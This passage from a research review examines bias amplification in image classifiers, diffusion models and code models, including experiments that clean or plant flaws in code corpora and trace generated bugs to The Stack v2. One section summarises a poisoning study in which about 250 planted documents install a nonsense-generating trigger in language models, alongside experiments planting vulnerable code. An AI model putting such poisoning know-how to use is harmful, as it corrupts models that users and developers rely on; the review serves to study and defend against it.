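The networks consistently amplified the bias at intermediate values of ε. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until that bias was close to its maximum, although it peaked at a lower ε on CIFAR-100 than on Fashion MNIST. There was no amplification at ε = 0, and amplification is impossible at ε = 0.5 because every inverted image is already negative. At ε = 0.5, the Fashion MNIST networks showed zero amplification, while the CIFAR-100 networks reduced the bias, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that an image was inverted.

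Hall and colleagues then varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 networks through their depth (8 to 110 layers), width (4 to 64 channels in the first layer) and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each time, amplification followed a V shape and was lowest at an intermediate capacity. The researchers suspect that a small network relies on inversion because it can learn little else, while a large one can learn to recognise the objects and still use inversion to make its predictions more confident.

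Unlike amplification, accuracy kept rising with depth and width, so the most accurate networks were not the ones that amplified least. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly three times as high. A developer who tunes a model only for accuracy may therefore get more amplification than necessary. Tuning for low amplification lowers accuracy somewhat and requires group labels, which for people can mean sensitive data such as race.

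Hall and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100 and keeping the number of weight updates constant. More data always improved accuracy, but amplification was highest at an intermediate size. They suggest that a network trained on very few examples learns accidental quirks of those examples and misses the planted pattern. Low amplification can therefore be a sign that a model has learned very little.

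Overconfidence did not reliably predict amplification. A network is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. As overconfidence rose, amplification increased among the larger networks but decreased among the smaller ones. The abstract of the conference version, *Bias Amplification in Image Classification*, does not list overconfidence among the factors that correlate with amplification.

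### Easy groups and hard classes

Amplification was strongest early in training. At ε = 0.3, the networks quickly became accurate on typical images but did very badly on exceptions. As they learned to recognise the objects, their accuracy on exceptions improved and amplification fell. Amplification rose slightly each time the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

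Hall and colleagues suspected that the early peak occurred because inversion is easier to recognise than the objects. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object determined the group. The network then showed early dampening instead of an early peak, and the dampening largely disappeared later in training.

They then varied the difficulty directly by blending pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, such as an aeroplane that set the class and a bird that set the group. The networks dampened the bias when the class image was more prominent. Amplification began to climb once the group image made up more than half of the blend, and it became positive when the group image dominated. The same planted correlation could therefore be dampened or amplified, depending on which image was easier to see.

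This is the study's most important result, because it means that the strength of a bias in a dataset does not determine whether a model will amplify it. It is also awkward for developers, who usually cannot change how hard a class or group is to recognise. Even measuring how hard a group is to recognise may require building a model that predicts a sensitive attribute.

Later experiments with other planted features support this explanation, although they mostly measure how much a model relies on a feature, not how skewed its output is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets with two features and varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. The networks relied too much on the easier feature even when it was less predictive. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*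 (2026) proves that a simplified kind of network learns a sufficiently strong spurious feature first.

The strength of the correlation matters as well as the difficulty. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks learned a spurious feature more easily when it predicted the label more reliably. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test that added textures to CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on a highly predictive texture early on often failed when the texture and object later indicated different labels. Making the images blurrier or noisier did not prevent this if the texture still predicted the label. Starting with a less predictive texture helped, but further training on biased images quickly undid the benefit.

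The decline in amplification during training may also look better than it is. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks form separate internal parts for the spurious feature and the real one, and retain the spurious feature even after fully learning the real one. A network whose amplification has fallen could therefore still respond to inversion.

### Amplification in balanced datasets

Hall and colleagues found zero amplification at ε = 0 partly because of the measure they used. When groups and classes are exactly balanced, the directional score is zero whatever the model does, because each increase in one class's share cancels a decrease in the other's. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) point out in *DPA* that real photographs can be balanced on every label and still contain hidden biases. If equal numbers of men and women are cooking but mostly the women wear hairnets, a model can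 still use the hairnets to link women with cooking.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured bias amplification by training an "attacker" network to guess a person's gender from the labels for the rest of the image. They selected MS-COCO images so that each object appeared equally often with men and women. The attacker was right 53% of the time when given the true labels, which is close to chance, and 63% of the time when given the output of a model trained to recognise the objects. The researchers then added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's output, and counted the remaining gap in the attacker's accuracy as amplification.

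| Dataset | Gap before balancing (percentage points) | Gap after balancing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| imSitu | 20.5 | 21.6 |

Balancing the labels had not reduced the gap. However, the comparison was uneven, because the attacker received the model's numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. Those scores can contain information about gender that never changes the model's answer. Tokas and colleagues calculated the same kind of gap for nine networks on balanced imSitu images and found that it was close to zero. They used different networks and settings, so the reason for the disagreement is uncertain.

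Tokas and colleagues also propose their own measure:

(M − D) / (M + D)

The influence of gender on the recognised activity is measured by training two attackers to make predictions from a person's gender. M is the score of the attacker that predicts the model's answers, and D is the score of the one that predicts the true labels. On balanced imSitu images, the highest amplification value for any network was 0.0034, meaning M was only about 0.7% higher than D. The effect was larger in the other direction, from objects to gender, on balanced MS-COCO images. One network's value was 0.023 when the person was visible and 0.104 when a box covered the person, so M was about 5% and 23% higher than D, respectively. With the person covered, the network relied more on unlabelled objects such as skis. Hidden features can therefore cause amplification in balanced data, but the effect may be small unless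 the task forces the model to use them.

Balancing each object separately can also leave combinations of objects unbalanced. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) reports amplification for combinations in balanced versions of MS-COCO, imSitu and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. This evidence is weaker because the paper's directional measure cannot detect dampening, as Tokas and colleagues show.

Models can also widen an accuracy gap when group and label are not linked. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) created two groups of equal size from CIFAR-100, one easy and one hard. In one example, the network had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. They measured amplification with the joint-to-separate ratio that Subramonian and colleagues later adopted. Across 30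 such tasks, the ratio was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. LeNet may have had a smaller gap only because it did poorly on both groups.

Bell and Sagun agree with Hall and colleagues that amplification peaks early in training, but their results on model capacity differ. In Bell and Sagun's experiments, wider networks amplified the gap less and weight decay made almost no difference. These results do not directly contradict those of Hall and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Bell and Sagun also cite earlier work in which larger networks harmed the worst-off group when the data were unbalanced but helped it as the groups became more balanced.

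Bell and Sagun found the same problem with real faces. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs in FairFace, with equal numbers of images and the same age distribution for each annotated race. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the accuracy gap was larger than it would have been if a separate model had been trained for each group.

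### From small classifiers to image generators

Results from small classifiers may not carry over to large generative models. Hall and colleagues' networks chose the likelier of two classes, which can itself amplify a bias, whereas a generative model usually samples its output. The networks also made 500 passes over a small dataset, far more than a large model makes, and had one clearly visible planted bias to learn. A large model learns many overlapping associations and often goes through post-training before use. The V shape therefore does not show whether a model with billions of parameters will amplify a bias, or whether making it larger would reduce the amplification.

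Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained small diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, on handwritten sixes and nines in ratios from 60:40 to 90:10. The shallowest models roughly reproduced the ratio, while deeper ones made too many sixes, the more common digit. A shallow model with about as many parameters as the deepest one behaved like the other shallow models, so depth affected amplification more than size did. When the models were trained on CelebA, where 58% of the faces are women's, women made up 60% of the shallowest model's output and 71% of the deepest model's.

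Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, found much smaller changes on the same dataset. The output of their large diffusion model differed from the data by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the frequency of clear-cut attributes, including gender. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "young" or "smiling", the average was at least 3.3 points. Many faces lie close to the cut-off for these attributes, so a slight change in appearance can change the label the measuring software assigns. The averages also ignore direction, so they combine amplification with dampening.

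Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts in a small diffusion model than in a large one, but they varied the models' width, not their depth, so the two studies' findings on model size may be compatible. The studies' results still differ on how much a capable generator changes the gender ratio in CelebA, possibly because of the models' architectures.

An image generator can create a skew even when its training data is balanced. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, studied models trained on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in its ten categories. An older model called DDPM drew frogs in 19% of its images, nearly twice the correct 10%. For EDM, a newer model from Nvidia, the categories were off by an average of about 10% of their correct share with the standard sampling procedure and 12% to 17% with a coarser one, so part of the skew came from the sampling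 procedure rather than from what the model had learned. A version of EDM that accepts a category as an instruction produced the right proportions when Khilar requested equal numbers of each.

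## Experiments that remove or plant flaws in code corpora

Hall and colleagues' method for images also works for code. Researchers train two copies of a model on datasets that differ only in how many flaws they contain, give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the results. Some experiments remove flaws from a real corpus, and others add them.

### Retraining without the flagged code

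Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, took Python functions with English descriptions from The Stack, using 4.41 million for training and 551,641 for testing. They then ran Semgrep, a static analyser that searches source code for known faulty patterns without executing it. Its 686 rules cover security, correctness, maintainability and other aspects of quality. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the training functions and found syntax errors in another 0.84%.

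The researchers fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained on two trillion tokens, mostly code. They trained one copy on all the training functions and the other on the 94% that remained after they removed the flagged and syntactically incorrect ones. Each copy then completed every test function from its description and first line. The researchers also tested both copies on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests that check whether the code works.

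| | Flagged functions | Functions with syntax errors | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written training functions | 4.98% | 0.84% | – |
| Model before fine-tuning | 7.09% | 15.45% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned on all functions | 5.85% | 7.13% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on cleaned functions | 2.16% | 6.68% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the share of flagged functions by 63%. Both copies started from the same model and trained with the same settings, so the flawed examples almost certainly caused the difference. The cleaned dataset was 6% smaller, but removing a random 6% would be very unlikely to have such a large effect. In one test, the models had to hash a vehicle's listing number, or turn it into a scrambled code. The copy trained on the full dataset used MD5, which Semgrep flags as insecure, while the copy trained on the cleaned data used the safer SHA-256.

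The paper also reports an odds ratio of 6.37, which can make the effect sound larger than it is. That figure comes from a paired test, which uses only the prompts where exactly one of the two copies wrote flagged code. Overall, the copy trained on everything wrote flagged functions 2.7 times as often as the other copy.

Removing syntax errors from the fine-tuning data had much less effect, lowering the rate of syntax errors in the output only from 7.13% to 6.68%. The model therefore probably did not learn most of these errors from that data.

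The copy trained on all the functions slightly amplified the bias towards flawed code, since 5.85% of the functions it generated were flagged, compared with 4.98% in its training data. The model's rate before fine-tuning was 7.09%, so some of the excess may be left over from its earlier training. The data for that training are not public.

### Which flaws became more common

The mix of flaws changed much more than their overall rate. Violations of best practice, such as opening a file without specifying its text encoding, made up about 53% of the issues in the training data but 25% in the output. Maintainability issues, which make code harder to understand or change, rose from about 20% to 65%.

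These shares do not show whether each type became more or less common, because the total changed too. Semgrep found an average of 1.4 issues in each flagged human function and 2.3 in each function it flagged from the copy trained on everything. Combining the paper's totals and percentages gives these approximate rates:

| Issues per 1,000 functions | Human-written training functions | Model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on cleaned functions |
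|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 37 | 52 | 33 | 8 |
| Maintainability | 14 | 50 | 87 | 25 |
| Security | 14 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Correctness | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All types | 70 | 114 | 133 | 41 |

Best-practice issues were slightly less common in the model's output than in the data, while maintainability issues were about six times as common. Two faults that are rare in human code caused most of that increase. In one, the model left the parentheses off a method call, so the program referred to the method without running it. In the other, it wrote an "if" statement whose two branches did the same thing.

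Cleaning the data reduced maintainability issues by 71%, so even the few human examples of these faults seem to have made the model more likely to produce them. Some reports of missing parentheses may be false alarms, because a function taken out of its class does not show whether a name such as "is_ready" refers to a method or to a stored value, which needs no parentheses. However, Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's reports by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct.

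The copy trained on all the data did not amplify security issues. It produced about 9 per 1,000 functions, against about 14 in the data. The paper sometimes describes the training percentages as shares of flagged functions instead of shares of issues. If they are shares of functions, the data had at least 10 security issues per 1,000 functions, so there was still no amplification. Cleaning reduced security issues by 45%, compared with 69% for issues of all types, so most of the overall reduction came from less serious faults.

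### How far the result extends

The experiment used Semgrep both to clean the data and to evaluate the output, so the second copy may have learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects while still making similar mistakes in other forms. The manual check does not rule this out, because it tested for false alarms and not for flaws Semgrep had missed. Checking the output with a different analyser, or trying to attack the generated programs, would have been a stronger test.

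The researchers also changed only the fine-tuning data. The model had probably seen many flawed programs before fine-tuning, which may be why 2.16% of its functions were still flagged after training on the cleaned set. Cleaning the whole corpus could therefore have a larger effect. It could also have a smaller effect, because fine-tuning came last and used examples in the same format as the test.

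Each condition had a single training run, and the model was far smaller than those behind current coding assistants. HumanEval is also too small to rule out a modest loss of ability, since one percentage point is only one or two problems. Improta and colleagues limit their conclusions to this model, language and dataset.

Few other studies are as well controlled. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. Few of the studies it covered changed one property of the data while keeping everything else the same. Ten linked vulnerable training code to insecure output, but these included audits and deliberate attacks as well as experiments on training data.

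### Rewriting flawed code

Deleting a flawed function also removes whatever useful information it contained. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model rewrite the flawed parts. They worked with about 450,000 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of GitHub code, and targeted "code smells", signs of poor design that do not necessarily stop a program from working. SonarQube, another static analyser, found more than 200,000 smells, about two thirds of which broke naming rules.

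The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 6.7 to 16 billion parameters, on the original functions and on the rewritten ones. They then counted the smells in 1,000 functions from each version.

| Model | Smells before fine-tuning | After training on original functions | After training on rewritten functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 |
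| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

Training on the original functions made all three models slightly worse, while training on the rewritten functions made them much better. None of the models amplified the bias. The human-written functions contained about 450 smells per 1,000, nearly three times the rate in code from the models trained on them.

Improta and colleagues' model appeared to amplify flaws, while these models dampened them. In both experiments, however, the overall rate after training on uncleaned data (flagged functions in one, smells in the other) was between the model's earlier rate and the rate in the data. Whether a fine-tuned model appears to amplify or dampen a bias may therefore depend partly on its rate before fine-tuning.

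The rewritten data also made the models more accurate. Qwen2.5-Coder filled in a missing line correctly 81.6% of the time before fine-tuning, 78.7% after training on the original functions and 88.3% after training on the rewritten ones. However, the models may have learned from good coding practices in the rewriting model's output as well as from the absence of smells. Rewriting can also break code. In a check on 50 projects, 91.3% of the rewritten code still worked correctly. As in the Semgrep experiment, the same analyser was used to guide the cleaning and to evaluate the output.

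*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison between deleting and rewriting code. The researchers continued the general training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for about 50 billion tokens per run. Python code from The Stack v2 made up 16% of the training mix, and only this part changed between runs.

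| Python code in the training mix | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9% |
| Without files that had syntax errors | 37.9% |
| Also without files that scored poorly on a style checker | 39.5% |
| Remaining files rewritten in a consistent style | 48.6% |
| Rewritten again to be self-contained and efficient | 54.0% |

The two filters deleted about 41% of the files and raised the score by less than three points. Rewriting the code added another 14.5 points, but a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, did the rewriting, and some of the gain may come from what that model had learned. The experiment extends the evidence beyond fine-tuning, but only on whether code works, because the researchers did not measure security.

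A consistent style in training data can strongly shape a model's habits, as a side effect of the rewriting shows. The rewritten code followed Python's convention of naming functions in lower case with underscores. Models trained on it scored worse on another benchmark because they "corrected" unconventional function names that the tests required them to keep. Fujii and colleagues dropped that benchmark from their evaluation.

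There is little evidence on the effect of removing only insecure code from training data. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one copy of a small model on 113,811 CodeSearchNet functions and another on the 94% that passed Bandit, a security analyser. They tested each copy on only five tasks, and most of the output was too broken to judge. In the one usable comparison, a database lookup, the copy trained on all the functions wrote code that put the username directly into the query, which lets an attacker alter the command, while the copy trained on the filtered set used a safe placeholder. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak. A later section covers methods that tune models directly for secure code.

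### Adding vulnerable examples

Adding flaws in measured amounts can show how strongly a model responds to each extra example. Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2023) did this in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, using a dataset of 823 descriptions paired with Python snippets. They replaced between 5 and 40 safe snippets, about 0.7% to 5.8% of the training set, with vulnerable versions that did the same job. Each experiment used one of three types of flaw: mishandled input, insecure configuration or poor data protection. The researchers then inspected the models' answers to 100 test descriptions by hand.

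With no vulnerable examples in the training set, none of the three models wrote vulnerable code. With 20 (2.9% of the set), the two models pre-trained on large amounts of code wrote vulnerable snippets for 12% to 41% of the relevant test descriptions. For these two models, every five extra examples raised the rate by about 5.3 percentage points on average, and the highest rate was 81%. The third model, which was not pre-trained, was less affected but also worse at writing code overall.

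The paper points out that 81% is more than 13 times the share of vulnerable examples in the training set. But the whole training set is the wrong baseline for measuring amplification, because most of its snippets had nothing to do with the planted flaw, while the researchers chose test descriptions that could lead to it.

A fairer baseline is the share of training snippets of the same type that were vulnerable. The dataset had 73 snippets with data-protection flaws, and the test set used 33 of their descriptions, which left about 40 for training. Replacing 20 of these with vulnerable versions made about half of the comparable examples vulnerable. Both pretrained models then wrote vulnerable code for 33% of the matching test descriptions, so they dampened the bias. For mishandled input, about 27% of the comparable examples were vulnerable, and the two models' rates were 12% and 41%, so one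 dampened the bias and the other amplified it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that more flawed examples lead to more flawed output, but weak evidence of amplification. The planted flaws barely affected how closely the models' code matched the reference answers, so a developer who checked only general quality would probably have missed the flaws.

Naturally occurring flaws do not always have such a clear effect. In a side experiment, *Poison with Style* (2026) took vulnerable programs from The Stack, removed the vulnerable functions and fine-tuned models to fill them back in. This did not significantly increase some dangerous flaws, including those that let an attacker run system commands or alter database queries. The paper suggests that the models had already had extensive safety training, and that the programs varied so much that the models would have needed many more examples.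 In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, by contrast, the training and test descriptions were closely related.

Showing a model flawed code in its prompt has even less effect. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, put one real function in each prompt, in either its vulnerable or its repaired form. Models reproduced the vulnerability just as often when they saw the repaired version as when they saw the vulnerable one. This result does not contradict the training experiments, because a single example in a prompt does not change the model's weights.

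### How few examples are enough

Research on poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful examples in training data, gives the clearest evidence that a tiny share of a corpus can affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents in which nonsense followed a trigger phrase, to find out how many were needed to make the models write nonsense after that phrase too.

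In these experiments, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would mean planting more documents for larger models because they train on more text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

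Training on 250 insecure files would not necessarily make a coding model generally insecure. The trigger phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so nonsense followed it every time, however large the rest of the corpus was. The model needed only enough examples to learn the connection. An ordinary insecure pattern competes with safe code for the same purpose, so the proportion of insecure examples should matter, as the theory of cross-entropy training predicts. The vulnerable files that Jahanshahi and Mockus found in The Stack v2 contain many different flaws and are mixed with a great deal of safe code.

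The planted behaviour was also simple and may not last. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such behaviour would survive post-training.

Their result probably matters most for rarely used libraries. If a corpus contains only a few hundred examples of a library and nearly all of them copy the same insecure setup, a model has almost no safe examples to learn from. Adding billions of lines of code that use other libraries would do little to correct the flaw.

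## Tracing generated bugs to an open code corpus

Retraining on cleaned code shows that flaws in training data can cause flaws in output, but it does not show where a particular bug came from. To investigate that, researchers can search a model's training data for bugs that programmers made, then give the model the code that came just before each one. If the model writes the bug, they can say whether the corpus contained it.

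### Codex and single-statement bugs

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later studies, though it was done without access to the training data. It tested Codex, the OpenAI model that then powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and two families of freely available models. The test cases were mistakes from popular Java projects that programmers had later fixed by changing one statement, such as one that called the wrong method or used the wrong variable.

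The researchers dropped every case in which the fix also changed other code, then removed duplicates. This left 16,899 pairs, each a buggy statement and its fix, with identical code before both. Each model continued that code once, and the researchers checked whether the continuation contained the exact bug or the exact fix.

The largest Codex model wrote the known bug 4,452 times, the known fix 2,267 times and something else 10,180 times. Across all nine models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.3 to 2.1. Exact matching could miss a fix written differently, but the researchers read about 400 unmatched continuations from each model family and judged roughly 90% to be neither the bug nor the fix.

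Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later. Jesse and colleagues therefore expected Codex to have seen mostly the fixed versions, which made the result surprising. They could not check this, and the data may still have included outdated copies of the buggy files.

### How a Data Portrait tests exposure

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, looked for the same 16,899 pairs in The Stack v2. The full corpus takes up 68 terabytes, so they used a Data Portrait, a compact record of a dataset's contents that Marone and Van Durme (2023) introduced. It works in three steps:

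1. The builders cut each file into consecutive pieces of 50 characters, ignoring spaces and line breaks. (Al-Kaswan and colleagues call these characters "tokens", but they are much shorter than a language model's tokens.)
2. Hash functions turn each piece into a few positions in a long row of bits, and the builders set those bits to 1. This structure, called a Bloom filter, stores no text and takes up only 90 gigabytes.
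3. To check some code, the tool slides a 50-character window along it, one character at a time, and hashes each window. If all the matching bits are 1, the window counts as found.

The tool misses a short snippet if it falls across a cut between two pieces, but a snippet of 99 characters always contains at least one whole piece. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore padded shorter statements to 99 characters with the code on either side. They counted a statement as seen if its score was at least 90%, which a 99-character query reaches with a single match.

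The test can report a match for text that is not in the corpus. Different pieces of text can share the same bits, so about 0.1% of windows that are not in the corpus appear to be. A 99-character query contains 50 windows, so the chance of at least one false match is about 5%. A match also covers only 50 of the 99 characters, which may include only half of a short statement. If the bug and the fix differ only in the other half, the tool will report both as seen even when the corpus contains only one.

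The tool can also miss real exposure, because renaming a variable or editing a neighbouring line is enough to prevent a match. Lozhkov and colleagues also trained StarCoder2 on pull requests, which show proposed changes to a project with the old code, and a portrait of source files alone would not cover these. Even a correct match proves only that the text was in the corpus. A model may not memorise one example among billions, as Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*.

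### What the corpus contained and what the models wrote

| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

Overall, the corpus contained the fix for 27% of pairs and the bug for 19%. This is probably because Lozhkov and colleagues took the latest revision of each project from a September 2023 archive, more than four years after the last of these fixes. The bugs that remained had often lasted a long time. Where the corpus contained only the bug, programmers had made an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to the project) before fixing it, which gave other people more time to copy it.

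Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested three sizes of StarCoder2, the 4-billion-parameter Mellum from JetBrains, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. The Stack v2 supplied much of the code each model was trained on, although JetBrains has not published all of Mellum's training data. Each model generated five continuations for every pair at a temperature of 0.8.

All the models reproduced the bug more often than the fix in every exposure category. The rate of bugs was highest when the corpus contained only the bug and lowest when it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the corpus had a much smaller effect. It modestly increased the rate of fixes from StarCoder2 and made little or no difference to SmolLM3. StarCoder2 wrote the bug about as often when the corpus contained both versions as when it contained only the bug.

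These differences suggest that exposure to a bug makes a model more likely to write it, but they are weaker evidence than a retraining experiment because the pairs were not assigned to categories at random. The bugs in the "only the bug" category had escaped notice for longest, so they may simply be the most natural mistakes. Jesse and colleagues found a similar pattern. The bugs that Codex reproduced had taken programmers a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix.

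Errors in the exposure test could instead hide part of the influence of exposure. With a 5% chance of a false match per query, up to about half of the 1,109 pairs in the "only the bug" category might really belong in the "neither" category. Including these unseen pairs would make the "only the bug" category look more like the others.

Copying cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the models also favoured the bug when the test found neither version in the corpus.

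### Likelihood scores and generated code

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the models' preferences without generating any code. They gave each model the buggy and fixed versions of a statement and recorded the probability of every token. One of their scores, the minimum token probability, favours the version whose least likely token has the higher probability. Others average the probabilities over the whole statement. The table gives the share of pairs in which each score favoured the fix for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2.

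| Found in The Stack v2 | Minimum token probability | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 76% | 57% | 54% |
| Both versions | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| Only the fix | 68% | 62% | 60% |
| Only the bug | 78% | 44% | 38% |

The averages leaned towards whichever version was in the corpus. The minimum preferred the fix in every category, and its range across StarCoder2, Mellum and SmolLM3 was 68% to 79%. (The figures for Mellum need some caution. Perplexity, another of the scores, is the inverse of the geometric mean and should always prefer the same version, but the paper reports different results for the two.)

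The researchers conclude that the models have learned that the fix should be more probable, but sampling can still produce the bug. The minimum token probability isn't enough to support this, because it depends on a single token. A model's chance of writing a statement is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and none of the paper's seven scores measures that product. Suppose the bug and the fix each have two tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35 for the bug and 0.4 and 0.4 for the fix. The fix has the higher minimum, but the model will write the bug 21% of the time and the fix 16% of the time.

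The two tests also weight the pairs differently. The scoring test counts every pair equally, however improbable both versions are. In the generation test, most matches come from pairs where the model gives one version a high probability. Suppose that in 75 of 100 pairs the model gives the fix a probability of 0.2% and the bug 0.1%, while in the other 25 it gives the bug 60% and the fix 10%. The fix is more probable in three quarters of the pairs, yet the model will write the bug nearly six times as often as the fix.

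The least likely token might still help to identify bugs. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found, in ten Java projects, that a simple statistical language model assigned lower probabilities to buggy code than to other code, and higher probabilities once programmers had fixed it. A single wrong name in an otherwise ordinary line would lower the minimum sharply but barely change the average. However, the minimum favoured the fix least often when only the fix was in the corpus, so it does not seem to reflect what the models learned from these particular fixes.

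The effect of exposure also depended on the type of bug. For wrong numbers, when only the fix was in the corpus, Mellum's geometric mean was higher for the fix in 87 pairs and for the bug in 31. When only the bug was in the corpus, the counts were 56 and 102. This makes sense because the surrounding code often doesn't indicate the right number. For wrong operators, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, all the models favoured the fix whichever version was in the corpus.

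### Is this amplification?

The corpus contained more of the fixes than of the bugs, but the models wrote more of the bugs. This simple count suggests that the models amplified a bias towards bugs, but it may be misleading because the exposure categories record only whether a version was present, not how often. Some snippets appeared dozens or even hundreds of times, so a model could have seen far more copies of the bugs than of the fixes.

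The choice of test cases is a bigger problem. Every pair is in the collection because a programmer wrote the bug and nobody noticed it at first. The collection leaves out places where programmers wrote the correct line straight away, so even a model that exactly reproduced programmers' habits could appear to favour bugs.

For example, suppose programmers make a certain mistake 1% of the time in 95 out of 100 situations and 80% of the time in the other five, or about 5% of the time overall. Most of the recorded bugs will come from those five situations. A model that made the mistake at the same rates as the programmers would therefore write the bug in about 65% of test cases drawn from the recorded bugs, even though it had not amplified the mistake.

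The prompts add to this difficulty. The code before the statement is the same for the bug and the fix, so it does not directly reveal either one. But a programmer made the mistake while looking at that code, and it may not show what the statement should do. When Jesse and colleagues added an automatically generated comment describing the correct statement, the largest Codex model wrote 5,149 fixes instead of 2,267. That comment partly revealed the answer, but even a comment generated from the buggy statement raised the number of fixes to 3,880, along with the number of bugs.

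The models did better than the programmers in the collection, who had written the bug in all 16,899 places. The largest Codex model wrote the bug in 26% of those places and the fix in 13%. These figures don't measure amplification. A proper test would find all the similar situations in the corpus, including those where programmers made no mistake, and compare the share of bugs there with the share in the model's output.

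A different set of bugs gave a different ratio of bugs to fixes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code preceding each of 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs. GPT-4o wrote the exact fix 151 times and the exact bug 152 times. The largest StarCoder2 wrote 31 fixes and 27 bugs, so it did not show the preference for bugs that Al-Kaswan and colleagues found in the same model. All seven models were more accurate on ordinary lines from the same projects, which supports the idea that bugs tend to occur where the right code is hard to predict.

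Guo and colleagues interpret the exact copies of bugs as signs of memorisation, but they did not check the training data. Other evidence on Defects4J is mixed. Ramos and colleagues found 80% of its source projects in The Stack, along with strong signs that one older model had memorised many of the fixed files. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) found surprisingly little sign that code models relied on memorisation for Defects4J.

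Larger models did not reliably do better. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found little difference between the versions of StarCoder2 with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. In the earlier study, the ratio of bugs to fixes in the CodeGen family fell from 1.94 at 350 million parameters to 1.30 at 16 billion. The larger model wrote more of both, but fixes increased faster. The largest Codex model, which outside estimates put at 175 billion parameters, still had a ratio of 1.96. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so the results may not apply to the coding assistants people use now.

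## Tracing gender associations to open text and image corpora

Amplification is easier to test for with gender associations than with bugs. Researchers can count how often a corpus pairs an occupation with women and with men, prompt the model for people in that occupation, and do the same count on its output. The hard part is deciding which pictures or sentences in the corpus to count.

### Stable Diffusion and its training captions

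In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training data, the English-captioned part of LAION-5B. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training images whose captions contained the job title and generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used software to select images that showed a single face and label the person's perceived gender. In a check on 200 images, 98% of the software's labels matched the majority view of seven people.

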